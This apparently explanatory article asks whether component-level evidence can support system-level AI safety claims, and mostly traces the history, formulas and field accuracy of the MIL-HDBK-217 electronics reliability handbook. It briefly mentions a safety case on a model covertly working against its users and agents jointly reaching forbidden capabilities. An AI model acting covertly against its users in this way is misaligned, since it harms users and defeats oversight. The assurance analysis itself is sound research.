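# Can component-level safety evidence add up to system-level assurance for AI?

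## What does it mean for safety evidence to compose?

Compositional safety assurance is the attempt to justify a claim about the safety of a whole system using evidence about its parts. AI developers do some version of this when they release a product. They test a model for one dangerous capability at a time, test the safeguards one by one, and then have to decide whether the whole system is safe enough. Electronics engineers have had a similar argument since the 1960s about how much they can infer about a piece of equipment from results for its parts.

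*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a system fails although no individual component appears to have failed. An AI maintenance assistant, which finds repair procedures for technicians, retrieves a superseded procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action.

Whether any part failed depends on the specifications. The retriever worked correctly if its specification required the document that best matches the question, but it failed if the specification required the best match among procedures still in force. In the second case, a test with one superseded document in the collection would probably have exposed the fault. The same goes for the model, which may or may not have been required to check the date, and for the technician. Every part can pass every test written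 for it and the machine can still get the wrong repair.

### Systems, components and evidence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for computing. It defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which make up its environment. A system consists of components bound together so that they interact. Each component is itself a system, and the division stops only where the inner structure can't be seen or is of no interest.

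Whether something is a component depends on how the system is defined. A language model is the whole system to the team that trains it, but only one part to a company that builds a maintenance assistant around it. For a claim about safety in use, the relevant system is everything involved in the deployment: the model, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions), the permissions, the people and the operating conditions. A component is any part of that system that someone assesses separately.

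Evidence is anything observed or proved that bears on a claim, such as a test score, a mathematical proof or a log of incidents in the field. Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated safety claim under stated conditions. A developer who feels confident without enough evidence doesn't have assurance, even if the product never hurts anybody.

A safety case, the usual way to set out the justification, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. It has since spread to fields such as car making and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was among the first papers to propose it for the most capable AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists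 three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. If the evidence is about components and the claim is about the whole system, the argument has to show how the evidence, taken together, supports the claim.

### Reliability and safety

Most of what people measure about components is reliability, which is a different property from safety. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. (In practice no one gets the risk to zero, so engineers argue for an acceptably low level of it.)

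A system can be reliable but still unsafe. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault arose, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the cooling water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere. Every component had worked to its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

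A system can also be unreliable and safe. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software with machine-learned parts, uses another of Leveson's examples, a pressure tank for flammable gas. Thicker walls make a rupture rarer, but any rupture happens at a higher pressure and does more damage. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safe even with thinner, less reliable walls. If the valve opens often, the tank doesn't store gas reliably, but it still doesn't explode.

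Researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. Leveson holds that a component which satisfies its requirements has not failed, however foolish the requirements. Avižienis and colleagues also count a service as failing when it follows a specification that describes the intended function badly, so by their definition the reactor's control computer did fail. Pan and colleagues go further and want the definition of failure for an AI system to include unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They also consider an assistant reliable when it notices a gap in its evidence and hands the question to a person. With failure defined that broadly, reliability and safety mean nearly the same thing. But somebody then has to write down all the unacceptable behaviour in advance, and that step is what went wrong at the reactor. Defining reliability more narrowly, as performing as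 specified, makes that problem easier to see.

Because of this distinction, an argument from component tests to system safety usually has to show both that results for the parts hold for the whole and that meeting a specification means doing no harm. A content filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests in a test set scores well on reliability, but how much harm results depends on what the other 1% contains, who sends those requests and what the rest of the system does with them.

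### Three things called components

People who discuss AI safety use "component" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically transfer to another.

"Component" can mean a capability of a single model. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, an early example, shows how to argue, as part of a safety case, that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Developers run comparable tests for biology and other domains, often against a threshold beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. Capabilities are unusual components, though, because they all come from the same trained network and nobody can remove one to test it alone, so the separate tests all examine the same network.

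A component can also be a module of a system, such as a model, a retriever, a filter, a monitor or a tool. This is closest to the ordinary engineering sense, and it is how the maintenance assistant has components. Modules often come from different companies. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the example of an imaginary robotics firm that wants to use a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. For that component, they tried to reuse a safety case Google DeepMind had published about the risk of a model covertly working against its users. They found serious doubts about its relevance and objections they could not answer, so they narrowed the proposed use and changed the decision itself. They report that developers of the most capable models do not currently supply component safety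 cases for customers to build on. A customer who wants to compose evidence therefore often lacks the largest piece, the safety case for the model.

Finally, a component can be one agent in a group. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps. Each agent may have passed its own tests before it was connected to the others. But *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone.

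These senses are nested, since a group contains agents, an agent contains modules, and one of the modules is a model with many capabilities. "All the components passed" could therefore be true at one level even if nobody has checked the others.

### Composition as a rule

Composing safety evidence means using a stated rule to derive a claim about the system from claims about its components. Without such a rule, there are only test results and someone's overall impression of them, and an outsider can't check that impression.

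Rules vary in how much they promise. Reliability handbooks for electronics use addition: look up a failure rate for each part, adjust it, and sum. A more cautious rule appears in *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a survey of the artificial environments in which people test AI systems. It grades each kind of supporting evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong and lets the claim have only the lowest grade among the kinds it depends on:

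$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here *D* is the claim about deployment, Rel(*D*) is the set of evidence types that would each invalidate the claim if they failed, and *e*(*d*) is the grade for each type. Suppose an agent does well on simulated websites, and its developer wants to show that it is safe to use on real accounts. The test records may be complete and repeatable, which earns two Strong grades. But if there is no evidence that the permission controls would contain the agent on a real account, that grade is Absent, and so is the grade for the whole claim. More simulated tasks won't raise the overall grade. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the agent can complete tasks with the tools and authority it had in the test.

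This rule combines kinds of evidence rather than parts of a machine, but it is an example of a modest rule. It can only limit how strong a claim can be. It doesn't give a probability of safety, and a full row of Strong grades doesn't prove that the evidence is jointly sufficient.

Contracts are a more ambitious approach, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The system-level argument then checks that one component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. In the maintenance assistant, the model's write-up assumes that the retrieved procedure is in force, but under the looser specification the retriever guarantees only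 that the text matches the question. Comparing the two contracts would reveal the mismatch before a technician started work. Zheng and colleagues don't present this as a finished method. They write that tests of perception, formal proofs and runtime monitoring are all useful, but that none automatically implies the complete machine is safe, and they call combining such evidence the central scientific problem.

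### What a composition rule needs

A rule for concluding that the system is safe to some stated degree needs five things, whatever arithmetic it uses.

1. Complete coverage of the ways to fail. The component claims, taken together, have to address every route to the harm in question. An essay from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, compares the search for such routes to looking for needles in a haystack: having found several, the searcher still doesn't know whether any remain. *AI Sandboxes* gives the example of a driving test that varies the weather extensively but leaves out the rare case of a hidden pedestrian combined with late braking.

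2. Matching operating profiles. An operating profile is the mix of tasks, inputs, stresses and conditions that a system meets in use. Results from one profile may be badly wrong for another. Leveson points out that the chance of a bird strike causing an aircraft accident is much higher at Midway Island than at most other places, so a general figure would mislead anybody flying there.

3. Known dependence between components. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred, together they might miss one in ten thousand, or they might both miss the same one in a hundred. A common-cause failure is a single cause that makes several components fail together. Nuclear engineers traditionally assumed that a plant's protection system and its physical barriers would fail independently, because they work on different physical principles, and from that assumption they calculated very low accident probabilities.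 Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software invalidates it.

4. Known interactions. Dependence concerns parts that fail together, whereas interactions can do harm when every part is working. The reactor's computer held the water flow steady, as its instructions required, at the one moment when the reactor needed more. To rule this out, somebody has to know what each component passes to the others, what the others take it to mean, and what happens when the timing is unlucky.

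5. Stability over time. The evidence has to describe the system that is running now. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, and they want the affected parts retested after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. Zheng and colleagues hope for something cheaper, in which a new component that honours the old contract needs only a local check.

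These needs overlap, since an interaction that nobody thought of is also a gap in coverage. Weaker conclusions require less. For example, the lowest-grade rule from *AI Sandboxes* can cap a claim without any knowledge of dependence, because it doesn't try to establish that the system is safe. It still relies on coverage, because the cap may be too high if the list omits a necessary kind of evidence.

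### Why compare AI with electronics?

The dispute in electronics is a useful comparison because the composition rule there was explicit. Engineers added up a handbook's numbers for the parts, and once the equipment was in service, people could compare the total with the failures they counted. Critics of the handbooks wanted engineers to study the processes that cause failures, such as corrosion or fatigue. Both camps had to state their assumptions. But the analogy proves nothing about AI. Models don't corrode, and unlike capacitors, they face users who may reword a request until it works. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that the main reason given for using safety cases in AI, their record in safety-critical industries, no longer holds if the techniques behind that record aren't adopted too. The history of electronics can suggest which assumptions to check and how they tend to go wrong,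 but finding out whether they hold for AI models and agents requires evidence about those systems.

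## How does a reliability handbook predict a system's failures from its parts?

A reliability handbook contains tables and formulas for estimating the failure rate of each electronic part. Engineers then add these rates up. A component here is one physical part, such as a resistor or a transistor, and the system is the equipment that contains it. The best-known handbook is the US military's MIL-HDBK-217, and many of the others started as adaptations of it.

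### From vacuum tubes to Revision F

The handbook grew out of trouble with vacuum tubes, the glass devices that amplified and switched signals before the transistor. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces its origins to the 1940s, when tubes were the most failure-prone components in electronic systems. The critique, printed as an appendix to a National Research Council report on defense systems, is hostile to the handbook but useful on its history. Once buyers began to specify how reliable equipment had to be, they needed a way to estimate its reliability before it was built. Before the military handbook appeared, RCA, a major tube manufacturer, published mathematical models for this purpose in TR-1100, a report that the trade magazine Electronics Cooling dates to November 1956.

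The Navy issued Revision A in December 1965. The Air Force then took over the handbook and in 1973 published Revision B, which introduced the kind of formula that engineers still use. Other researchers had been developing models of the physical processes that cause failures, but the Air Force left those out. Later revisions were mostly attempts to keep up with new parts. When engineers extended Revision B's memory-chip formula to 64K chips, they calculated an average of 13 seconds between failures. The Air Force published Revision C in 1979 partly to correct this.

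The last revision, F, is the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991). It is dated 2 December 1991, not December 1995 as Peter and colleagues state. Two notices amended it. The first, in July 1992, corrected typographical errors. The second, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), appeared on 28 February 1995 and added new models for resistors, capacitors and several other kinds of part. It also added a warning on the cover that the handbook was for guidance only, and contractors no longer had to comply if it was cited as a requirement.

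In December 2007 the defense standards office ordered a complete Revision G of the handbook. According to VITA Technologies, the Navy center responsible hoped to finish it by the end of 2009. But in *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts*, Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024) still give February 1995 as the last update. They also report that satellite makers commonly use the 1995 version to show that they meet a contract's reliability figure.

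### The rate for one part

The prediction starts with field data on how many parts of a given type failed over how many hours of operation. Ten failures in 25 million part-hours would give a rate of 0.4 failures per million part-hours.

Because the parts in such a data set differ in type, packaging, temperature and other variables, the handbook's developers used regression, which estimates how much each variable contributes to an outcome. Peter and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The analyst first checks how strongly each variable correlates with the failure rate, then fits an equation that expresses the rate in terms of the variables that matter. Data are scarce, so the analyst keeps even incomplete records and may treat "missing" as its own category. The result is a base failure rate for each type of part and a set of multipliers, which engineers call pi factors.

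Regression has trouble separating the effects of correlated variables. Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, points out that the developers treated part quality and environment as statistically independent, although buyers tended to put better parts in harsher environments. If nearly all the high-grade transistors are in missiles and nearly all the low-grade ones are in offices, the data can't show how much of the difference in failures comes from the grade and how much from the environment.

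For one family of transistors, the formula is a base rate times five factors:

$$\lambda_p = \lambda_b\,\pi_T\,\pi_R\,\pi_S\,\pi_Q\,\pi_E$$

Peter and colleagues present this as the formula for bipolar transistors (a common type) in general, but in Revision F it applies only to low-noise types that work above 200 MHz and below one watt. The values for that family follow.

| Term | What it represents | Value in Revision F |
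|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>b</sub> | Base failure rate | 0.18 per million hours |
| π<sub>T</sub> | Temperature inside the transistor | 1.0 at 25°C, 4.2 at 100°C |
| π<sub>R</sub> | Power the transistor is rated to handle | 0.43 up to 0.1 watt, 0.96 near 0.9 watt |
| π<sub>S</sub> | Applied voltage as a share of the rated voltage | 0.11 at 30% or less, 1.0 at the full rating |
| π<sub>Q</sub> | Quality grade | 0.5 for the best military grade, 5.0 for the lowest |
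| π<sub>E</sub> | Environment | 0.5 in orbit, 1.0 in a controlled room, 24 in a missile launch, 250 when fired from a cannon |

Each factor has its own table or equation. For temperature *T* in degrees Celsius, the equation is

$$\pi_T = \exp\left[-2114\left(\frac{1}{T+273}-\frac{1}{298}\right)\right]$$

This has the same form as the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to describe how reactions speed up with heat. It takes one steady temperature, so it can't represent a part that repeatedly heats up and cools down.

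Ordinary low-frequency transistors get a sixth factor for their application: 1.5 if they amplify a signal and 0.7 if they switch it on and off. The handbook's own worked example is a package of two such transistors in a sheltered part of a ship. For the first one, the calculation is

$$0.00074 \times 2.2 \times 1.5 \times 0.68 \times 0.21 \times 2.4 \times 9 \approx 0.0075$$

failures per million hours. The numbers after the base rate are the factors for temperature, application, power, voltage, quality and environment. The second transistor runs slightly cooler and at a lower voltage, which brings its rate down to about 0.0038. The package gets the sum, 0.011. A plastic-cased part would have a quality factor of 8 instead of 2.4, and so more than three times the predicted failure rate, whoever made it.

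Not every formula is a plain product. For most integrated circuits, Revision F has one term for the chip and another for its package:

$$\lambda_p = (C_1\pi_T + C_2\pi_E)\,\pi_Q\,\pi_L$$

*C*<sub>1</sub> depends on the complexity of the chip and *C*<sub>2</sub> on the package and its number of pins, so the temperature factor multiplies only the chip's share of the failure rate and the environment factor only the package's. The last factor, π<sub>L</sub>, accounts for learning. It doubles the rate for a type of device that has just gone into production and falls to 1 after two years of production.

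### From parts to equipment

These calculations belong to the parts stress method, which requires the temperature and electrical load of every part. Engineers know those only when the design is nearly complete. For earlier stages, including bids, the handbook has a simpler method called parts count. The engineer needs only the number of parts of each type, their quality and the intended environment:

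$$\lambda_{\text{system}} = \sum_i N_i\,\lambda_{G,i}\,\pi_{Q,i}$$

*N*<sub>i</sub> is the number of parts of type *i*, and λ<sub>G,i</sub> is their generic failure rate under typical stresses in that environment. The parts count method usually gives a higher failure rate than the parts stress method.

In both methods the engineer adds up the parts' failure rates. A full prediction also includes the circuit boards, the solder joints and the connectors between boards, and assigns the wires between connectors a rate of zero. In a checklist for reviewers, the Department of Defense noted that many predictions omit some of these items and that engineers often assume favorable temperatures, environments and quality grades. All these errors make the equipment look more reliable than it is.

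### Why the rates add

Suppose that a working part has the same chance of failing in the next hour however old it is. Call its failure rate λ, and let *R*(*t*) be the probability that it is still working at time *t*. In a very short interval *dt*, a fraction λ*dt* of the surviving parts fail, so

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\lambda R, \qquad R(0)=1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is exponential survival. The same proportion of the remaining parts fails in every hour.

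Now suppose that the equipment stops as soon as any one part fails. Reliability engineers call this a series system, whether or not the parts are wired in series. It works at time *t* only if every part does. If the parts fail independently of one another, the probability of that is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$R_{\text{system}}(t)=e^{-\lambda_1 t}\times e^{-\lambda_2 t}\times\cdots\times e^{-\lambda_n t}=e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots+\lambda_n)t}$$

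The system therefore behaves like a single part whose failure rate is the sum of the individual parts' failure rates. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by that sum.

The failure rates of independent parts in a series system add at any given moment, even if they change with age. But an engineer needs constant rates to take one number per part from a table and apply the total to equipment of any age.

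Revision A gave a single figure of 0.4 failures per million hours for every integrated circuit made on one chip, regardless of manufacturer, use or environment. If we ignore its other parts, a board with 100 of these circuits has a predicted failure rate of 100 × 0.4 = 40 per million hours. Its MTBF is 1,000,000 / 40 = 25,000 hours, and the probability that it survives 1,000 hours is *e*<sup>−0.04</sup>, or about 96%. With 200 circuits, the MTBF would halve to 12,500 hours and the probability of surviving 1,000 hours would drop to about 92%.

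A typical board with an MTBF of 25,000 hours, nearly three years of continuous use, would fail sooner than that. Survival at 25,000 hours is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, so only 37% of the boards would get that far without a failure. The formula also treats a ten-year-old board that still works as if it were new.

Engineers don't expect electronics to fail at a constant rate over their whole lifetime. The traditional bathtub curve shows the failure rate starting high because of manufacturing defects, levelling off, and rising again as parts wear out. Kosinski and colleagues explain that handbook rates are meant for the flat stretch in the middle. Users have to assume that testing has already removed the defective parts and that the equipment will be retired before wear-out begins. Revision F uses a constant rate for everything except motors, whose failure rate rises with time.

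The sum also doesn't account for backups. If a designer adds a second power supply that can take over from the first, the sum goes up, even though the equipment is less likely to stop. The Department of Defense referred engineers to a separate standard, MIL-STD-756, to calculate an effective failure rate for systems with redundancy.

### What buyers gained

The main attraction was getting a reliability estimate before there was anything to test. A buyer could put a reliability requirement in a contract, and a bidder could respond with a calculation from a parts list. Designers could also see which parts contributed most to the predicted failure rate, whether more cooling would help and where a backup might be worth adding. None of this took much expertise, because the user could find the right table and multiply without knowing how a part such as a capacitor fails.

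Handbooks also appealed to US procurement agencies because they standardized predictions. The agencies worried that competing designs would be hard to compare if each supplier made predictions from its own data, according to an Electronics Cooling article that favors the rival, physics-based approach. The predictions didn't need to be accurate for this purpose, as long as the errors affected every bidder in about the same way.

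That only works if everyone uses the same handbook. Nicholls reports predictions for one circuit card with about 240 parts, all for the same mild environment and temperature. Among the older handbooks in the comparison, the highest prediction is 53 times the lowest. A British Telecom handbook gives 2.59 failures per million hours, while one issue of the Bellcore handbook, which American telephone companies used, gives 137.85.

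The Department of Defense wrote in Revision F of the handbook that a prediction "should never be assumed to represent the expected field reliability", and pointed out that comparing designs doesn't require the prediction to match reliability in the field. It also warned that people who treat the prediction only as a number to beat can usually find a way to beat it without improving the equipment. Contracts encouraged this, because buyers who wanted a number above some threshold got one. Peter and colleagues add that because contracts so often named the handbook, other sources of failure rates, such as independent experiments, gradually disappeared.

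### How later handbooks changed the method

Telcordia SR-332, the descendant of the Bellcore handbook, lets users combine its predictions with their own evidence. Isograph's *Telcordia SR-332*, a software vendor's description, lists three methods. Method I is a parts count, Method II combines the parts count with laboratory tests, and Method III combines it with field records. SR-332 also includes a multiplier for the first year of use, when defects are still showing up. The multiplier depends on how long the factory ran the part before shipping it. Since Issue 2, published in 2006, users have been able to calculate upper confidence bounds as well as a single estimate, according to ReliaSoft's *Bellcore/Telcordia Predictions*.

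Combining a prediction with data is a form of Bayesian updating, in which new observations revise an earlier estimate. With a constant failure rate, the usual version is simple. The engineer treats the prediction as if it came from *a* failures in *b* hours, then adds the *n* failures actually observed in *T* hours:

$$\lambda_{\text{updated}}=\frac{a+n}{b+T}$$

An engineer might give the board's predicted rate of 40 failures per million hours the same weight as 2 failures observed in 50,000 hours. If boards in service then run for 150,000 hours with 2 failures, the updated rate is 4 in 200,000 hours, or 20 per million. The handbook's figure matters less as field data accumulates. But the initial weight is a judgment, and when there is little data it can determine the updated rate.

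The Reliability Information Analysis Center, which the Department of Defense funded, released 217Plus in 2006. Nicholls, who worked there, describes it as a repair of the older method. If a formula multiplies all its factors together, the result becomes unrealistic when they are all at their highest or all at their lowest. 217Plus instead adds separate terms for different causes of failure:

$$\lambda_p=\pi_o\lambda_o+\pi_e\lambda_e+\pi_c\lambda_c+\lambda_i+\pi_{sj}\lambda_{sj}$$

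The terms cover operating stress, environmental stress, power or temperature cycling, induced damage such as static discharge, and solder joint failures. The multipliers for one cause no longer inflate the terms for the others. 217Plus also assigns a failure rate to a part that sits unpowered on a shelf, so it counts calendar hours rather than operating hours.

217Plus still adds up the components, but it adjusts the total with process grades, which score how well a company handles design, manufacturing, management and the like. These grades can matter more than the parts. For the card in Nicholls's comparison, changing the grades from "best" to "worst" commercial practice raised the prediction from 0.30 to 19.65 failures per million hours, with no change to the parts list. The method uses grades because equipment also fails for reasons that no parts list contains, but they make much of the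 prediction depend on somebody's assessment of a company. Like SR-332, 217Plus lets users update the result with test and field data.

The French handbook, FIDES, goes further towards physical causes. The French defense procurement agency started the project in 2001 with eight companies. DGA (2016), a presentation by the agency, explains that French firms had been using Revision F with correction factors, but that this "tuning" was working less and less well. FIDES has been available since 2004, and Bourbouse (2019) describes it as based on the physics of failure, with support from test data and field returns. Its basic formula is

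$$\lambda=\lambda_{\text{physical}}\times\Pi_{\text{PM}}\times\Pi_{\text{process}}$$

The first term adds up the effects of physical stresses over each phase of the product's life. For an aircraft computer, the phases might include sitting on the runway, climbing and cruising. The second term reflects how well the part was made, and the third comes from an audit of how the company develops, builds and maintains the product. Peter and colleagues reproduce a comparison of five handbook methods in which only FIDES identifies failure mechanisms.

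Kosinski and colleagues found that all the prediction tools they reviewed, including SR-332, 217Plus and FIDES, still assume a constant failure rate. They recommend handbook calculations mainly for comparing design options. As a source of failure rates for spacecraft parts, they rank these calculations third, after data from parts already in orbit and life tests on the ground.

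## How well did handbook predictions match what happened in use?

Handbook predictions were often wrong by a factor of two to ten, and sometimes by much more. Military equipment mostly failed more often than predicted, while commercial computers and airline electronics mostly failed less often. Nearly all the comparisons use mean time between failures (MTBF), so a prediction that is too high is too optimistic.

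### The SINCGARS radios

In 1987 the US Army tested radios from nine vendors for SINCGARS, its program to buy a new combat radio. Each radio had a handbook prediction. *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches* (Cushing, Mortin and colleagues, 1993) reports the results, which Peter and colleagues reprint.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Error in the prediction |
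|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | +728% |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | +1,615% |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | −15% |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | +221% |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | +3,822% |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | −67% |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | +419% |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | +145% |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | −15% |

Six of the nine predictions were too optimistic. Vendor E's predicted MTBF was 39 times the observed value, while vendor F's radio lasted three times as long between failures as predicted. The predictions varied by less than a factor of four, but the observed MTBFs varied by a factor of 135, so the predictions reflected little of the actual difference in reliability between the radios.

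These figures come from a test rather than years of service. The table also has no failure counts, so it is hard to judge how precise the observed values are.

### Defense systems in general

*Reliability Predictions* (Jais, Werner and Das, 2013) covers a wider range of military equipment, including communications devices, missile launchers and aviation training equipment. Jais and colleagues asked agencies across the Department of Defense for system-level predictions and for the MTBFs that the same systems had demonstrated in testing or in the field. They kept only the predictions that relied purely on the military handbook or its descendants.

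All of those predictions were too high, by factors of 1.2 to 218. At a factor of 218, a crew that expected a failure every 1,000 hours would have one about every four and a half hours.

### Commercial and airline equipment

Peter and colleagues also collect results for fourteen commercial and aviation products from several studies. The ratio of measured to predicted MTBF ranges from 0.54, for an aircraft audio selector, to 12.2, for a yaw damper (a device that reduces an aircraft's side-to-side swinging). Only two products did worse than predicted, and the other twelve lasted at least twice as long between failures as predicted. The median ratio is about four.

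The text around this table contradicts it in two places. Peter and colleagues write that two studies of computer systems found measured MTBFs "considerably lower" than predicted, but the table's figures from one of those studies, for a hard disk, a power supply and several circuit boards, show measured MTBFs 2 to 5 times higher than predicted. The table is probably right, because *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the same study, by the computer maker Tandem, and reports that measured MTBFs always exceeded predictions, by a factor of 1.5 to 5. The text also gives the gap for office workstations and PC servers as three orders of magnitude, but the ratios in the table are 11.8 and 7.5, or about one order of magnitude.

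None of these studies establishes why the military predictions were too optimistic and the commercial ones too pessimistic. Possible reasons are that military contractors often needed a high predicted MTBF to meet a requirement and their equipment was then used in rough and varied conditions, while commercial manufacturers used parts that had improved since the handbooks' data were collected. The definition of a failure also matters. Electronics Cooling notes that parts removed from equipment in the field often work when retested. A company that doesn't count these as failures will report a longer MTBF than one that does.

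### Did the predictions at least put designs in the right order?

Defenders of the handbook have relied heavily on the argument that its predictions can at least be used to compare designs. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, is one way to test that claim. It equals 1 if the orderings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Jais and colleagues applied it to their defense systems and concluded that handbook predictions could not be used to compare them.

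The SINCGARS table is small enough to do by hand. Rank the radios by predicted MTBF and again by observed MTBF, with vendors D and E sharing a rank because their predictions tie. If *d* is the difference between a radio's two ranks and *n* is the number of radios, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 55.5}{9\times 80}\approx 0.54$$

With nine radios, the correlation would have to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this result could be luck. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so the rankings could have been anything from slightly misleading to very good.

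Of the 35 pairs of radios with different predictions, the handbook put 24 in the right order. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have got vendor I's, the second best of the nine. But the handbook gave D and E identical scores, although D lasted twelve times as long between failures, and it ranked G above F, which lasted nearly fifteen times as long.

An older study has a larger sample. Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton (1968), in *Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment*, compared predicted and observed MTBFs for 34 pieces of ground equipment, including radars, receivers, displays and computers. They worked for the contractor TRW on behalf of the US Air Force. They also prepared new predictions themselves, so no vendor was trying to win a contract with these numbers. They calculated ordinary linear correlations with the observed values:

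| Prediction method | All 34 | 20 analog | 14 digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military handbook, Revision A | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Air Force reliability notebook, assuming high-grade parts | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Neither method was much use for analog equipment. The correlation of 0.96 for digital equipment is impressive, but it depends heavily on one item whose MTBF was more than four times that of any other. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a single extreme value, is still about 0.87 for the same fourteen items, calculated from the study's figures. This is real evidence for the defenders, but the test was fairly easy because the observed MTBFs ranged from about 200 hours to about 345,000. Predicting whether a large computer or a small timing unit will be more reliable is easier than choosing between nine radios built for the same job.

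Bellinger and colleagues also found that the methods agreed well with one another, with correlations of about 0.9 across all the equipment. Agreement between two handbooks is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The commercial and aviation table gives predicted and measured MTBFs in hours for nine of its products. The rank correlation between the two is exactly zero, but I wouldn't put much weight on that because the products are an odd assortment from different studies.

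All these tests compare products from different companies or with different functions. The defence is strongest when one team compares two versions of its own board, for the same use and from the same factory, because many of the handbook's errors should then affect both versions equally and cancel out. None of these studies tests that case directly.

Handbook predictions can lead designers in the wrong direction because the formulas predict better reliability at lower temperatures but ignore temperature swings. According to Electronics Cooling, such predictions led designers of the Comanche helicopter to cap the temperature inside its chips at 65°C. At one time, meeting that limit required cooling to as low as −40°C where the electronics were mounted. The resulting temperature swings were known to cause standing water and failures of their own, but a handbook comparison would still have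 rated the colder design as more reliable.

### Old data

Some of the error came from the predicted failure rates of individual parts. In the most extreme case, a formula for chips with a sixteenth of the memory was used on a larger memory chip and predicted 13 seconds between failures.

Later editions corrected the formulas, but only after the technology had moved on. Pandian and colleagues report that the complexity factor for one common type of memory chip was 20 times lower in Revision F than in Revision E, published only about four years earlier. Anyone who used the older edition in the meantime was penalizing memory chips heavily. According to a comparison reproduced by Peter and colleagues, new types of device were not covered for roughly their first five to eight years, so engineers had to use the rate for the closest older part.

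Handbook predictions could also differ from one another by far more than the factor of 53 in Nicholls's comparison. Electronics Cooling describes a memory board with 70 chips in a mild environment at 40°C. Depending on the handbook, its predicted failure rate ranged from 700 failures per billion hours (one every 163 years) to 4,240,460 (one every ten days).

### The dispute over constant failure rates

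The handbooks' assumption of a constant failure rate was controversial almost from the start. Peter and colleagues cite two studies from 1961 in which the failure rates of electronic systems fell over time. Supporters of the constant rate treated such results as anomalies, and could also explain a falling rate as the early stage of the bathtub curve. But in 1971 Peck published tests of semiconductors whose failure rate kept falling for many thousands of hours, a long time for the early stage to last. The explanation at first was that the batches contained abnormal devices, called "freaks".

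Two of the commercial handbooks responded by extending the early stage, Bellcore to 10,000 hours and SAE, the automotive engineers' society, to 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous operation. That leaves little of the flat stretch for most products. In 1981 Wong published a paper on the demise of the bathtub curve, and the following year a supporter of constant rates alleged that the data against them were fraudulent. Peter and colleagues write that no analysis accompanied the allegation. Wong and a co-author later proposed a "roller coaster" curve, a bathtub curve with humps.

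According to Electronics Cooling, the failure rate looked constant for so long largely because the records were messy. They mixed equipment of different ages and conditions, and they included accidents and botched repairs. Mixing ages is enough to make the rate look constant. If every lamp in a large building wears out after about a year and the caretaker replaces each one when it fails, the building will contain lamps of every age after a few years. Failures will then arrive at a steady pace, although no individual lamp has a constant failure rate.

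Economou's 2004 conference paper, *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions*, defended the assumption of a constant failure rate for practical purposes. Economou, an engineer at a maker of network equipment, argued that a typical electronic product was on the market for two to five years, and that most of its parts would not wear out in that time. A constant rate would be too low in the first months and a little too high afterwards, but the errors would roughly average out. Economou accepted that the assumption fails for a product with a ten-year life. Its owner might buy too many spares in the early years, and these could pass their shelf life before the equipment began to wear out.

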